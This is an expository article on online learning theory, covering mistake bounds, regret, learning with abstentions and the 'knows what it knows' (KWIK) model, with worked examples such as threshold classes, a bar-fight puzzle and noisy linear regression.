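# Learning that must be right or say "I don't know": KWIK learning, online abstention and costly mistakes

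## Online prediction, regret and the option to abstain

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that learn while they work, with no separate training period. The algorithm answers a question, receives the right answer and adjusts itself before the next question, as a spam filter does when a user moves a message out of the junk folder. Theorists want to know how many errors such an algorithm must make before it has learned its task, and the classical bounds hold for any order of the questions.

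Most of this theory requires the algorithm to answer every time. In fraud detection or medical diagnosis, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one, and a person can review the doubtful cases. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) had these two uses in mind in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, which studies algorithms that may also reply "I don't know" but must give no more than a preset number of wrong answers. Other authors have allowed no wrong answers at all.

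### The protocol

Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) set out the protocol that most later work uses. In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts its label (0 or 1), and then sees the true label. A *mistake bound* caps the total number of wrong predictions, whatever the order of the inputs.

Inputs may be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that later inputs resemble earlier ones, or an adversary may choose them. The adversary is an imaginary opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and everything that has happened so far. A bound that holds against the adversary holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that reacts to the learner's behaviour. Littlestone pointed out that such a bound does not determine when the mistakes will occur. The adversary can repeat a single input for as long as it likes before moving on to inputs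 that the learner cannot yet handle.

The labels need some restriction too, because no learner could do better than guessing if the adversary tossed a coin for each label. Theorists therefore give the learner a *hypothesis class* H, a set of candidate labelling rules, and in the simplest case they assume that some rule in H labels every example correctly (the *realizable* assumption). The learner knows H but not which rule is correct. The rules in H that agree with every label so far make up the *version space*, and the inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree form the *disagreement region*. Outside that region the learner can predict with certainty, because all the rules in the version space give the same label and one of them is correct.

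### A class of 1,024 thresholds

Suppose the points 1 to 1,023 lie on a line and there are 1,024 rules. Rule j gives label 1 to every point below j and label 0 to the rest. For example, the points could be weights and label 1 could mean that a shelf holds the weight, with j as the shelf's unknown limit. If the learner has seen that point 300 has label 1 and point 700 has label 0, rules 301 to 700 fit both labels, so the version space contains 400 rules. These rules disagree only on points 301 to 699, which form the disagreement region.

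Littlestone's halving algorithm predicts by majority vote of the version space. Each mistake eliminates every rule that voted with the majority, which is at least half of those remaining. The class starts with 1,024 = 2¹⁰ rules, so after ten mistakes only the true rule can be left, and the learner makes no more mistakes. By the same argument, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a finite class of N rules. A mistake can eliminate far more than half the rules. If the first input is point 100, then 924 rules vote for label 1 and 100 for label 0, so a wrong prediction cuts the version space to 100 rules. In general the algorithm has to list all surviving rules, and the list may be impractically long. For thresholds it needs only two numbers, the lowest and highest surviving rule, and *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) accordingly presents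 halving on this class as binary search.

Littlestone's *mistake tree* shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes. The adversary first shows point 512, on which the rules split evenly, and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the learner said 1, the label is 0, rules 1 to 512 survive, and the adversary next shows point 256. If the learner said 0, rules 513 to 1,024 survive and the next input is point 768. Each label leaves exactly half of the rules, so the adversary can continue for ten rounds and force a mistake in every one. The one remaining rule agrees with all the labels, so the realizable assumption holds. The adversary can also fix this rule at the outset, because it can work out a deterministic learner's predictions in advance. For a randomised learner, the argument gives a weaker bound of five mistakes on average, because an adversary who draws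 the true rule at random and follows the same tree makes every label a fair coin toss.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree, here 10. Littlestone proved that it equals the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve in the realizable case. The algorithm that achieves this bound works like halving, but it predicts the label whose surviving rules have the larger Littlestone dimension, not the label with more surviving rules. The Littlestone dimension can be much smaller than log₂ N, the mistake bound for halving. For example, if each rule gives label 1 to a single point and 0 everywhere else, log₂ N grows with the class, but a learner that answers 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake.

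### Random inputs and the VC dimension

When inputs are random, the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, matters instead. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class *shatters*, meaning that its rules can label the set in every possible way. The threshold class can give a single point either label, but it cannot shatter two points because no rule labels the lower one 0 and the higher one 1. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, while its Littlestone dimension is 10. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, since an adversary can build a mistake tree by asking about the points of a shattered set one after another.

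*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) restates a distinction that has organised the field since the 1980s. Finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random inputs, but a finite mistake bound against an adversary requires finite Littlestone dimension. A class can have finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, thresholds at any real number between 0 and 1. This class has VC dimension 1, but an adversary can keep bisecting the remaining interval and force a mistake in every round.

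The learner makes far fewer mistakes on the same class when the inputs are random, even though the rules are otherwise unchanged. Suppose it answers 1 only up to the largest point it has seen so far with label 1. It errs in round t only if the new input is the largest of all the inputs with label 1 up to then. Since the inputs come in random order, the chance of this is at most 1/t. Summed over a million rounds, this gives at most about 14 expected mistakes.

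### Regret

Often no hypothesis in the class is exactly right. Theorists then measure the learner by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. The hypotheses are often called experts, and the learner may follow their advice. In the realizable case, the best hypothesis has no loss, so regret is the number of mistakes.

Orabona's monograph *Online Learning* (2019) shows that a learner that must openly pick one expert per round can do badly, even with only two experts. The adversary gives a loss of 1 to whichever expert the learner picks and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T and one of the experts has lost at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The learner can avoid this by spreading its choice over the experts as a probability distribution, which it commits to before the adversary sets the losses. An appendix to *The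 Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) gives the standard guarantee that some strategy keeps the regret against m experts to at most √(2T log m) on every sequence. For 1,024 experts and a million rounds, this is about 3,700 (with natural logarithms), or less than half a per cent per round. The usual goal, formalised for example in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022), is for the worst-case regret per round to go to zero as T grows.

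A learner can have small average regret and still make a ruinous error, because dividing by the number of rounds, T, makes a single loss of any fixed size negligible when T is large enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, conclude that anyone who aims for vanishing average regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible.

### Four ways to account for an abstention

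The learner may also give a third reply, the *abstention* ⊥, which means "I don't know". A learner that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a guarantee about mistakes is useful only if it also accounts for abstentions. The literature contains four ways of doing this, and a theorem proved under one usually fails under the others.

The strictest approach is the 2008 "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model, which requires every prediction to be accurate and bounds the number of abstentions. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that any KWIK learner with at most B abstentions can be turned into an ordinary learner with at most B mistakes by guessing wherever it would abstain. The conversion does not work in reverse, because some classes are easy to learn with one mistake but require very many abstentions when no mistakes are allowed.

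A looser model from 2010 allows the learner up to k mistakes and counts how many times it must abstain to stay within that limit. Zhang and Chaudhuri work in this model, which reduces to KWIK when k = 0. On the 1,024 thresholds, a learner allowed ten mistakes never needs to abstain, because the halving algorithm makes at most ten.

One can also assign a fixed loss c to each abstention, with a loss of 1 for a mistake. This idea is older than online learning. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions in designing an optimum character-recognition system, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based model to his 1970 paper. If the probabilities are known, the best policy is to abstain exactly when the chance of error is greater than c. With two labels, abstention is pointless if c is one half or more, because a random guess has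 an expected loss of one half. Chow took the statistics of the problem as given. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, extended the model to a learner that has to learn them as it goes, and measured its performance by regret, including the loss from abstentions.

Goel and colleagues introduced the most recent scheme, for streams that mix random inputs with inputs injected by an adversary. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only in *clean* rounds, those with random inputs. The learner never finds out which rounds were clean. The reasoning is that a doctor who declines an ordinary case has failed at her job, but she shouldn't be blamed for declining a case made up to trick her.

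The table gives one representative guarantee for each scheme. N is the number of hypotheses in a finite class, K the number of experts, d the VC dimension and T the number of rounds.

| Scheme | When the learner sees the label | A guarantee | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes forbidden | after an abstention | at most N − 1 abstentions; 1,023 for the thresholds | Balsubramani |
| Budget of k mistakes | every round | at most (k+1)·N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions; 64 for the thresholds with k = 1 | Zhang and Chaudhuri |
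| Price c per abstention | after a prediction | regret of at most √(2(c²+1)T log K) | Cortes and colleagues |
| Abstentions charged in clean rounds only | every round | order of d log T mistakes and at most two expected charged abstentions, if the learner knows the clean distribution | Blanchard and colleagues |

The last row is the easiest to misunderstand. Its result depends on the VC dimension even though an adversary may inject any number of inputs. This does not contradict the infinite mistake bound for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, because abstentions on injected inputs are not penalized. If the adversary injected every input, a learner that always abstained would have zero error, whereas under the KWIK rules every abstention would count against it.

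When abstentions carry a loss, the regret guarantee does not cap mistakes. Cortes and colleagues compare the learner with the best expert, where each expert is a predictor paired with a rule for when to abstain. If that expert errs in one round out of twenty, the learner can too and still have low regret. With a mistake budget, Zhang and Chaudhuri's dimension is the exact optimum for mistakes and abstentions combined for deterministic learners, while the table gives only an upper bound on abstentions. For the thresholds with k = 1, the dimension is 44 and the bound in the table is 64.

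Abstaining (⊥) reveals the label in some models and hides it in others. In the KWIK model, the learner sees the label only when it abstains. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, abstaining hides the label, which is called *censored feedback*, so a learner that abstains whenever it is unsure may stay unsure indefinitely. Under *full feedback*, the learner sees the label after every round, whether or not it abstains. Blanchard and colleagues prove bounds for both censored and full feedback. When the learner does not know the clean distribution and the adversary fixes its injections in advance, their bound for censored feedback is worse by at most a constant factor.

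## The KWIK model and its basic algorithms

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed their model for programs whose own decisions determine which data they receive. For example, a program that learns a route by driving it may form a wrong belief early on and never visit the place where it would discover the error. They therefore wanted a learner that separates predictions its data support from guesses, and that receives a label only when it outputs "I don't know".

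### The protocol

The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H and two parameters, ε and δ. The adversarial environment secretly picks a target function from H. In each round, it can choose any input, and the learner either makes a prediction or abstains by outputting ⊥. The learner observes the true output only if it abstains.

A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the true output, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of abstentions in a run must stay below a cap B(ε, δ), called the *KWIK bound*. Li and colleagues say B should "ideally" be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, while Balsubramani's definition requires B to be polynomial.

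The parameter δ limits the probability that a run contains any inaccurate prediction. With δ = 0.01, that probability is at most 1% even over a million rounds, which is far stricter than allowing one prediction in a hundred to be wrong. The parameter ε matters for numerical outputs such as costs or probabilities. When the outputs are the labels 0 and 1, any ε below 1 requires the prediction to be exactly right.

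The algorithms in this section assume that the learner observes the output without noise. They make no errors as long as the target is in H, so they need neither ε nor δ. The model also covers noisy observations, such as coin flips from which the learner must estimate a probability, and these require δ.

### PAC learning and mistake bounds

KWIK borrows from two older models. In Valiant's 1984 PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner first receives labelled examples drawn from a fixed distribution, then predicts on new inputs from the same distribution without further labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of those inputs. Li and colleagues liken KWIK to PAC in that neither allows mistakes, which is a little generous to PAC, because a PAC learner may be completely wrong on that fraction of inputs. In KWIK, ε instead limits the size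 of the error on each input.

In KWIK, as in the mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the inputs. This matters for the driving program because the roads it sees tomorrow depend on what it predicted today, so no fixed distribution describes them. If the adversary holds back a difficult input for years, a mistake-bound learner may still get it wrong, whereas a KWIK learner has to abstain.

A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner by guessing wherever it would abstain. All its other predictions are correct, so it makes at most B mistakes. A mistake-bound algorithm can be converted into a PAC algorithm for the same class, so KWIK learnability is the most demanding of the three.

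The guessing trick has no counterpart in the other direction. Balsubramani illustrates this with the class in which each rule labels a single string of n bits 1 and all others 0. A learner that answers 0 until its first mistake makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the target. A KWIK learner cannot answer 0 to a new string while a rule that labels that string 1 still fits the labels seen so far. In the worst case it abstains on 2ⁿ − 1 strings, which for n = 20 is 1,048,575 abstentions to avoid one mistake. Other classes, including simple logical conjunctions, have similar gaps.

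Whether this class counts as KWIK-learnable depends on which quantity the cap must be polynomial in. The number 2ⁿ − 1 is exponential in the number of bits, n, but only one less than the number of rules. Balsubramani's definition measures a finite class by its number of rules, which makes every finite class KWIK-learnable in the noise-free case. His remark that some mistake-bound-learnable problems have no KWIK algorithm fits this example only if size is measured by n, as is usual when a class has a natural number of variables.

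Earlier models also let a learner opt out. In the sleeping-experts model, an expert may sit out a round but need not learn anything from doing so. In selective sampling, the learner requests labels at random, with a probability that changes over time, and the theorems bound the expected number of mistakes and requests. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner cannot use these algorithms unmodified, because it must, with high probability, make no mistakes. Apple tasting is closer to KWIK because the learner sees the true label only after giving one particular answer, as a person finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. To request information, though, the apple-tasting learner must make a prediction that may be wrong, whereas a KWIK learner can answer ⊥ without making a prediction.

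### The two models as games

Writing the KWIK and mistake-bound models as games between a learner and an environment makes the difference between them exact. In each round the environment picks an input, the learner replies, and the environment reveals a label that at least one surviving rule gives to that input. In the mistake-bound game the learner must predict, and it loses one point for each wrong prediction. In the KWIK game the learner loses one point for each abstention, and a wrong prediction has a payoff of minus infinity.

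Let V be the current version space and V(x, y) the part of it that gives label y to input x. For two labels, the learner's total loss in the mistake-bound game, with best play on both sides, is

M(V) = max over x of min over ŷ of max { M(V(x, ŷ)), 1 + M(V(x, 1 − ŷ)) },

where x ranges over the disagreement region. If that region is empty, the loss is 0. The learner has a real choice here, and it picks the prediction ŷ that leaves the environment with the worse options. In the KWIK game the infinite penalty removes this choice. On any input in the disagreement region the environment could declare the prediction wrong, so the learner has to abstain, and the loss is

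K(V) = 1 + max over x and y of K(V(x, y)),

again with x in the disagreement region and 0 if there is none. Only the environment still has decisions to make, and it looks for the longest possible chain of abstentions.

The 1,024 thresholds of the previous section show how far the two values can differ. The best mistake bound is 10, and the environment forces 10 mistakes by halving the version space in every round. To make a KWIK learner abstain as often as possible, the environment shows point 1 with label 1, which eliminates only rule 1, then point 2 with label 1, which eliminates only rule 2, and so on up to point 1,023. The learner abstains on all 1,023 points. Showing the points in halving order would cause only ten abstentions.

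### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm is *memorization*. The learner keeps a table of inputs and their outputs. If an input is in the table, it predicts the stored output. Otherwise it abstains and stores the output it then sees. It abstains at most once per input, so its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. Because it ignores H, it works for any class on a finite set of inputs but never generalises from one input to another.

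In *enumeration*, the learner starts with the whole class H as its version space. For each new input, it computes the output of every remaining rule. If the rules all agree, it predicts their common output. Otherwise, it abstains, sees the true output and deletes every rule that gave a different one.

For a finite class, the KWIK bound is |H| − 1. The target always survives because it agrees with every output the learner sees, so any unanimous prediction is correct. The learner abstains only when two surviving rules give different outputs. At most one of these outputs can be true, so the learner then deletes at least one rule. After |H| − 1 deletions only the target is left, and the learner never abstains again.

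On every sequence of inputs, enumeration abstains as few times as possible for a learner that is guaranteed never to err, even when that number is below |H| − 1. Whenever it abstains, two rules that fit all the evidence disagree, and either could be the target, so a prediction would risk an error. Abstaining on other inputs would not save abstentions later, because the surviving rules already agree on the output there, and seeing it eliminates none of them.

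Memory is a bigger problem, because enumeration, like halving, has to store every surviving rule unless the class allows a compact description of the version space.

### Ten patrons and a bar fight

Li and colleagues use a story about a bar to compare memorization and enumeration. The bar has n regular patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one of them, the instigator, is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows this rule but not who the two people are. Each evening, she wants to predict from the group in the bar whether there will be a fight.

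An input is a set of patrons, so with ten patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and memorization may abstain on every one of them. A rule is a choice of instigator and peacemaker, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 rules. Enumeration therefore abstains at most 89 times. (The 2008 paper gives the bound as n(n − 1), or 90, one more than its own theorem on enumeration yields.)

Suppose that patrons 1 to 5 come on the first evening. A fight breaks out if the instigator is among them and the peacemaker is among the other five, which is true of 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. With any of the other 65 pairs there is no fight, so the owner abstains. If she then sees a fight, only the 25 pairs remain possible. She can now predict some evenings with certainty. Whenever patrons 6 to 10 all come, the peacemaker is among them, so there will be no fight, whoever else is there. If patrons 1 to 6 come, she has to abstain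 again, because a fight will break out unless patron 6 is the peacemaker, which is true of 5 of the 25 pairs.

A quiet first evening would have ruled out fewer pairs, leaving 65. The learner doesn't choose its inputs, so it cannot ask for an evening that would split the pairs more evenly.

### Why the hidden labels cost nothing

Once the owner has predicted a fight, the protocol does not let her find out whether there was one. In the noise-free KWIK setting this makes no difference. Enumeration predicts only when all surviving rules give the same output, and since the target is one of them, the true output would agree with every rule in the version space and delete none. When Balsubramani relaxes the ban on mistakes, he switches to a protocol with labels in every round, because the two protocols are equivalent for a learner that makes no mistakes. In most other learning problems, including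 those with noisy data or a fixed penalty per abstention, not seeing the output after a prediction is a serious handicap.

The argument depends on the target being in H. If the bar has two instigators, the owner may reach a point where all surviving pairs agree and are all wrong. She would learn of the error if she saw the label, but the KWIK protocol doesn't show her labels after she predicts. With only two possible labels, the version space can also never become empty, because the learner receives a label only when surviving hypotheses disagree, and so at least one of them must match it. The original algorithm checks for an empty version space, which would show that the target is not in H, but this check can never trigger in the two-label case.

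### Linear functions without noise

The bound |H| − 1 gives no guarantee for infinite classes, which arise in many practical problems. For example, the output may be a linear function of n numbers, f(x) = w · x, with an unknown weight vector w. The weights can be any real numbers, so the version space starts infinite and usually stays infinite for several rounds.

The learner can still determine whether all surviving weight vectors give the same output for a new input x. It stores each input xᵢ on which it has abstained, together with the output yᵢ, and solves a system of linear equations to test whether x = a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ for some numbers a₁, …, aₖ. If so, the output must be a₁y₁ + … + aₖyₖ, whatever w is, and the learner predicts that value.

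If x is not a linear combination of the stored inputs, the stored data don't restrict its output, because some vector v is perpendicular to every stored input but not to x. Adding a multiple of v to w leaves the stored outputs unchanged but can give w · x any value. The learner therefore abstains and stores the new pair. The stored inputs are always linearly independent, and n-dimensional space can contain at most n linearly independent vectors, so the learner abstains at most n times. The algorithm is a form of enumeration that stores at most n input–output pairs instead of an infinite set of rules.

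The same argument improves the bound for the bar. Let xᵢ be 1 if patron i is present and 0 otherwise. If patron f is the instigator and patron p the peacemaker, the label is x_f − x_f·x_p, which is 1 for a fight and 0 for a quiet evening. This is a linear function of 55 quantities, the ten values xᵢ and the 45 products of two of them. A learner that uses only this linearity abstains at most 55 times. Enumeration uses more information and predicts whenever the linear learner could, so it also abstains at most 55 times. The bound of 89 assumes that each abstention eliminates only one rule, which cannot continue for long in the bar problem.

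### A navigation problem that defeats a guesser

Li and colleagues introduced the model with a small navigation task that uses the linear algorithm. An agent travels repeatedly from a source to a destination and tries to find the route with the lowest total cost. Each road segment has a known vector of three numbers, and its cost is the dot product of that vector and an unknown weight vector w, which is [1, 2, 0]. The agent observes the cost of each segment it crosses. Each of the three paths contains four segments with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each, and the paths differ in their remaining segments.

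| Path | Remaining segments | True cost | Guesser's estimate after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The 2008 paper also prints 15 as the cost of the bottom path, but its segments add up to 14.)

An agent that fits a weight vector to its data and trusts it would begin with the middle path, which has the fewest segments. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Many weight vectors fit these two facts, and a standard regression could well return [1, 1, 1], the one with the smallest norm. With those weights the middle path appears to have the lowest cost, so the agent takes it again. Its prediction of 13 is correct every time, so it gets no sign that anything is wrong. It never tries the top path, which costs one unit less per trip.

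A KWIK learner with the same data predicts only the costs it can derive. Since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], that segment must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom path must cost 14. The vector [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the two observed vectors, so the learner abstains on it. The agent provisionally treats an unknown cost as zero, which puts the top path at 12, and takes that path on its second trip. It finds that [0, 0, 1] does cost 0. With three linearly independent vectors, it can solve for w and predicts every cost correctly from then on.

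The strategy works whenever no segment has a negative cost. Because the agent sets unknown costs to zero, it never overestimates the cost of a path. If it knows the cost of every segment on the path it picks, that path is therefore the cheapest. Otherwise it crosses a segment whose vector is linearly independent of those it has seen. With d-dimensional vectors this can happen on at most d trips, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

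The guarantee requires the learner to abstain and the agent to be optimistic about the segments on which the learner abstains. An agent that avoided all those segments would know that the middle path costs 13 and the bottom path 14, and would stay on the middle path forever, just like the guesser. KWIK requires only that the learner identify the unknown segments, and doesn't specify whether the agent should explore or avoid them.

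### Partial knowledge and combined learners

A learner can often predict correctly on some inputs long before it has identified the target. Li and colleagues show this with a geometric class, in which the target function gives the distance from each point in the plane to some unknown point c. After one abstention, the learner knows that c lies on a certain circle around the first input. Abstaining on a different input gives it a second circle, and the two circles generally cross at two points. These points are mirror images across the line through the two inputs, so every point on that line is equally far from both. The learner can therefore predict the distance to c from anywhere on the line without knowing which of the two points is c. An input off the line causes a third abstention, which identifies c. The KWIK bound is 3, or d + 1 in d dimensions. If every input lies on the line, the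 learner never needs to find c.

One can also combine KWIK learners. Suppose there are k classes, each with its own KWIK learner, and the target belongs to at least one of them. The *union algorithm* of Li and colleagues passes each input to every remaining learner and abstains if any of them abstains or if two predict different outputs. It then passes the true output to the learners that abstained and removes any learner that predicted something else. A learner whose class contains the target is never removed, so when all remaining learners predict the same output, that output is correct. Each time the algorithm abstains, at least one learner has abstained or is removed, so the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the learners' individual bounds plus k − 1.

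For example, one learner can handle the functions |x − c|, which give the distance to an unknown point c on a line, and another the straight lines y = mx + b. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The combined learner abstains on the first two inputs, 2 and 8, and sees the outputs 2 and 4. On the third input, 1, the distance learner calculates c = 4 and predicts 3, while the line learner calculates m = 1/3 and b = 4/3 and predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the combined learner abstains, sees the output 3 and drops the line learner. It has now abstained three times, against a guaranteed maximum of five, and does not abstain again.

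The union algorithm also shows why the definition caps abstentions even when the target lies outside H, although the predictions may then be inaccurate. In the example, no line fits the data, so the target is outside the line learner's class. If that learner could abstain forever, the combined learner would have to do the same.

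## KWIK learning from noisy observations

In the noise-free algorithms, a single observed output could eliminate a hypothesis for good, but a noisy observation usually can't. Suppose the learner has to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. Flips can rule out only two hypotheses, that the coin never lands heads and that it always does. Every other probability stays possible after any number of flips, so an enumeration learner, which waits for the surviving hypotheses to agree, would abstain forever.

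The KWIK definition therefore relaxes the requirement that the learner never be wrong. When the learner abstains, it sees a random observation whose average is the true output. For the coin, the observation is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the true output is the probability of heads, p. The learner only has to estimate p, not predict individual flips. Its estimates must all be within ε of p, except with probability δ over the whole run.

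### Coins and dice

The coin learner abstains on the first m flips and from then on predicts p̂, the share of heads among them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives the KWIK bound

B = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is ln 40 / 0.02 ≈ 184.4, so the learner abstains 185 times. The number of abstentions depends much more on ε than on δ. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to 738, about four times as many, while cutting δ by a factor of 500, from 0.05 to 0.0001, raises it only to 496.

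The guarantee covers a run of any length because the learner makes only one estimate, so it has only one chance to be unlucky. If that estimate is bad, the learner repeats it in every later round and never finds out, because it sees no more flips. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every p. For a fair coin, the chance that the estimate from 185 flips is off by more than 0.1 is about half a per cent, a tenth of δ.

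For a die with n sides, Balsubramani gives a KWIK bound of order (n/ε²)·ln(n/δ). The logarithm comes from the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the learner only had to estimate each face's probability to within ε, it could treat the die as n coins, allow each a failure probability of δ/n, and stop after ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²) rolls. For a six-sided die with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 275 rolls.

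The extra factor n appears when the total error over all the faces must stay below ε. After m rolls, the typical error on a face with probability pᵢ is about √(pᵢ/m), and these errors can sum to √(n/m). That sum is below ε only when m exceeds n/ε², which is 600 rolls for an ordinary die with ε = 0.1.

### Linear functions with noise

The noise-free linear learner predicted whenever the new input was a linear combination of stored ones. With noisy labels, this rule can fail badly. Suppose the stored inputs are [1, 0] and [1, 0.01]. The input [0, 1] is 100 times the second minus 100 times the first, so the learner would predict 100 times the difference between their labels, which also multiplies the noise in each label by 100. If the labels are typically off by 0.1, the prediction is typically off by about 14.

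In *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl and Littman (2008) built a KWIK learner that measures this danger before it predicts. It fits a linear model by least squares, choosing the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the stored data. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the stored labels, q₁z₁ + … + q_m z_m. If the noise in one label has typical size σ, the noise in the prediction has typical size σ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q = (q₁, …, q_m). The learner uses ‖q‖ to measure how well past inputs cover the new one. When it has seen the same input m times, each qᵢ is 1/m and ‖q‖ is 1/√m, just as for a coin.

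The other measure, ‖v‖, covers directions in which the learner has little data. The learner splits the input space into n perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the matrix XᵀX, where the rows of X are the stored inputs) and, for each direction, adds up the squared components of all stored inputs. If this total is at least 1, the learner treats the direction as explored and uses it to compute q. The vector v is the part of the new input that lies in the remaining directions. The stored data barely constrain the weights in those directions, so the prediction may be off by an amount proportional to ‖v‖, however many labels the learner has averaged in the explored directions.

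The learner predicts if ‖q‖ is below one threshold and ‖v‖ is below another. Otherwise it abstains and stores the new example. Suppose both thresholds are 0.15 and the learner has seen the input [1, 0] a hundred times. For another [1, 0], ‖q‖ is 0.1 and ‖v‖ is 0, so it predicts. For [0.6, 0.8], ‖q‖ is 0.06 but ‖v‖ is 0.8, so it abstains. In the example with [1, 0] and [1, 0.01], the inputs' squared components along the less explored direction add up to about 0.00005, so the learner treats that direction as unexplored and abstains on [0, 1].

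Strehl and Littman's bound on the number of abstentions is of order n³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is ten million. With n = 1 and the same ε, it is 10,000, but a coin learner needs only a few hundred flips, which suggests that the analysis is loose.

### Where the ε⁴ comes from

Walsh, Szita and colleagues replaced the two measures with one in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012, first presented in 2009). Their learner keeps the matrix Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹, which starts as the identity matrix and shrinks in every direction the data cover. It predicts if ‖Qx‖ is below a threshold α and abstains otherwise.

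They bound the number of abstentions by tracking the trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries), which starts at n and stays positive. Each time the learner abstains, ‖Qx‖ is at least α, and adding x to the data lowers the trace by at least α²/2. The learner can therefore abstain at most about 2n/α² times. When it predicts, ‖Qx‖ is at most α. The squared weights on the past noise sum to at most ‖Qx‖, so the noise in the prediction is of order √α, and keeping it below ε requires α of order ε². Substituting this into 2n/α² gives a bound of order n/ε⁴, apart from logarithms and a term for the size of the true weights.

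Walsh and colleagues present this as an improvement by a factor of n², but their proof sketch has a weak point. The sketch bounds the chance of any bad prediction in the run by sorting the predicted rounds by ‖Qx‖ and counting them with the same trace argument. But the trace falls only when the learner updates Q, and in their algorithm, as in the KWIK protocol, the learner gets no label and makes no update in a round where it predicts. An adversary could therefore show it endlessly many inputs on which it predicts. The sketch also treats the weights on past noise as fixed, but they can depend on that noise if the adversary chooses x after seeing it. It is safer to read the n/ε⁴ figure as a bound for a learner that sees every label, on inputs that do not react to the learner.

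### Inputs fixed in advance

A bound much closer to the coin's is possible when the adversary must choose all the inputs before learning starts. *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) studies labels of +1 and −1 whose average is u·x, where the unknown vector u and the input x both have length 1. Its algorithm, Parametric BBQ ("bound on bias query"), always outputs a label and may also query the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of u·x is within ε of the truth in every round without a query. If it abstained whenever it queries, it would meet the KWIK accuracy requirement.

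In round t, the algorithm adds a bound on the bias of its estimate to a bound on the noise, and queries if the sum exceeds ε. The noise bound is ‖q‖·√(2 ln(2t(t+1)/δ)), where q again holds the weights on past labels. This allows round t a failure probability of δ/(t(t+1)), and these allowances add up to at most δ over any number of rounds. The number of queries after T rounds is of order

(d/ε²)·ln(T/δ),

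times a doubly logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that order d/ε² queries are necessary, so only the logarithms are open to improvement. A learner could not save effort by putting all its queries in an opening phase, because the adversary could fill that phase with uninformative inputs.

Because of the ln T, this is not strictly a KWIK bound, which has to hold for a run of unlimited length. Even if one input repeats forever, the number of queries keeps growing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule queries in each of roughly the first 4,100 rounds and has made about 6,300 queries by the millionth. A coin learner needs 738 flips for the same accuracy and then stops. Parametric BBQ continues because it sets aside some failure probability for each new round, even if the input is an old one, and it needs more data as that allowance shrinks.

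The proof depends on the inputs being fixed. The learner decides whether to query based only on the inputs, so if their sequence is fixed, the set of queried rounds is determined before any label arrives. The label noise is then independent of how the learner uses the labels, and a Hoeffding-type inequality applies to each round. An adversary that sees the labels can work out how the learner's weight vector differs from u and choose the next input in the direction of that difference. In d dimensions, the error in the worst direction is typically about √d times the error in a direction chosen beforehand. Strehl and Littman guard against this with a covering argument, which applies the union bound to a fine grid of possibilities.

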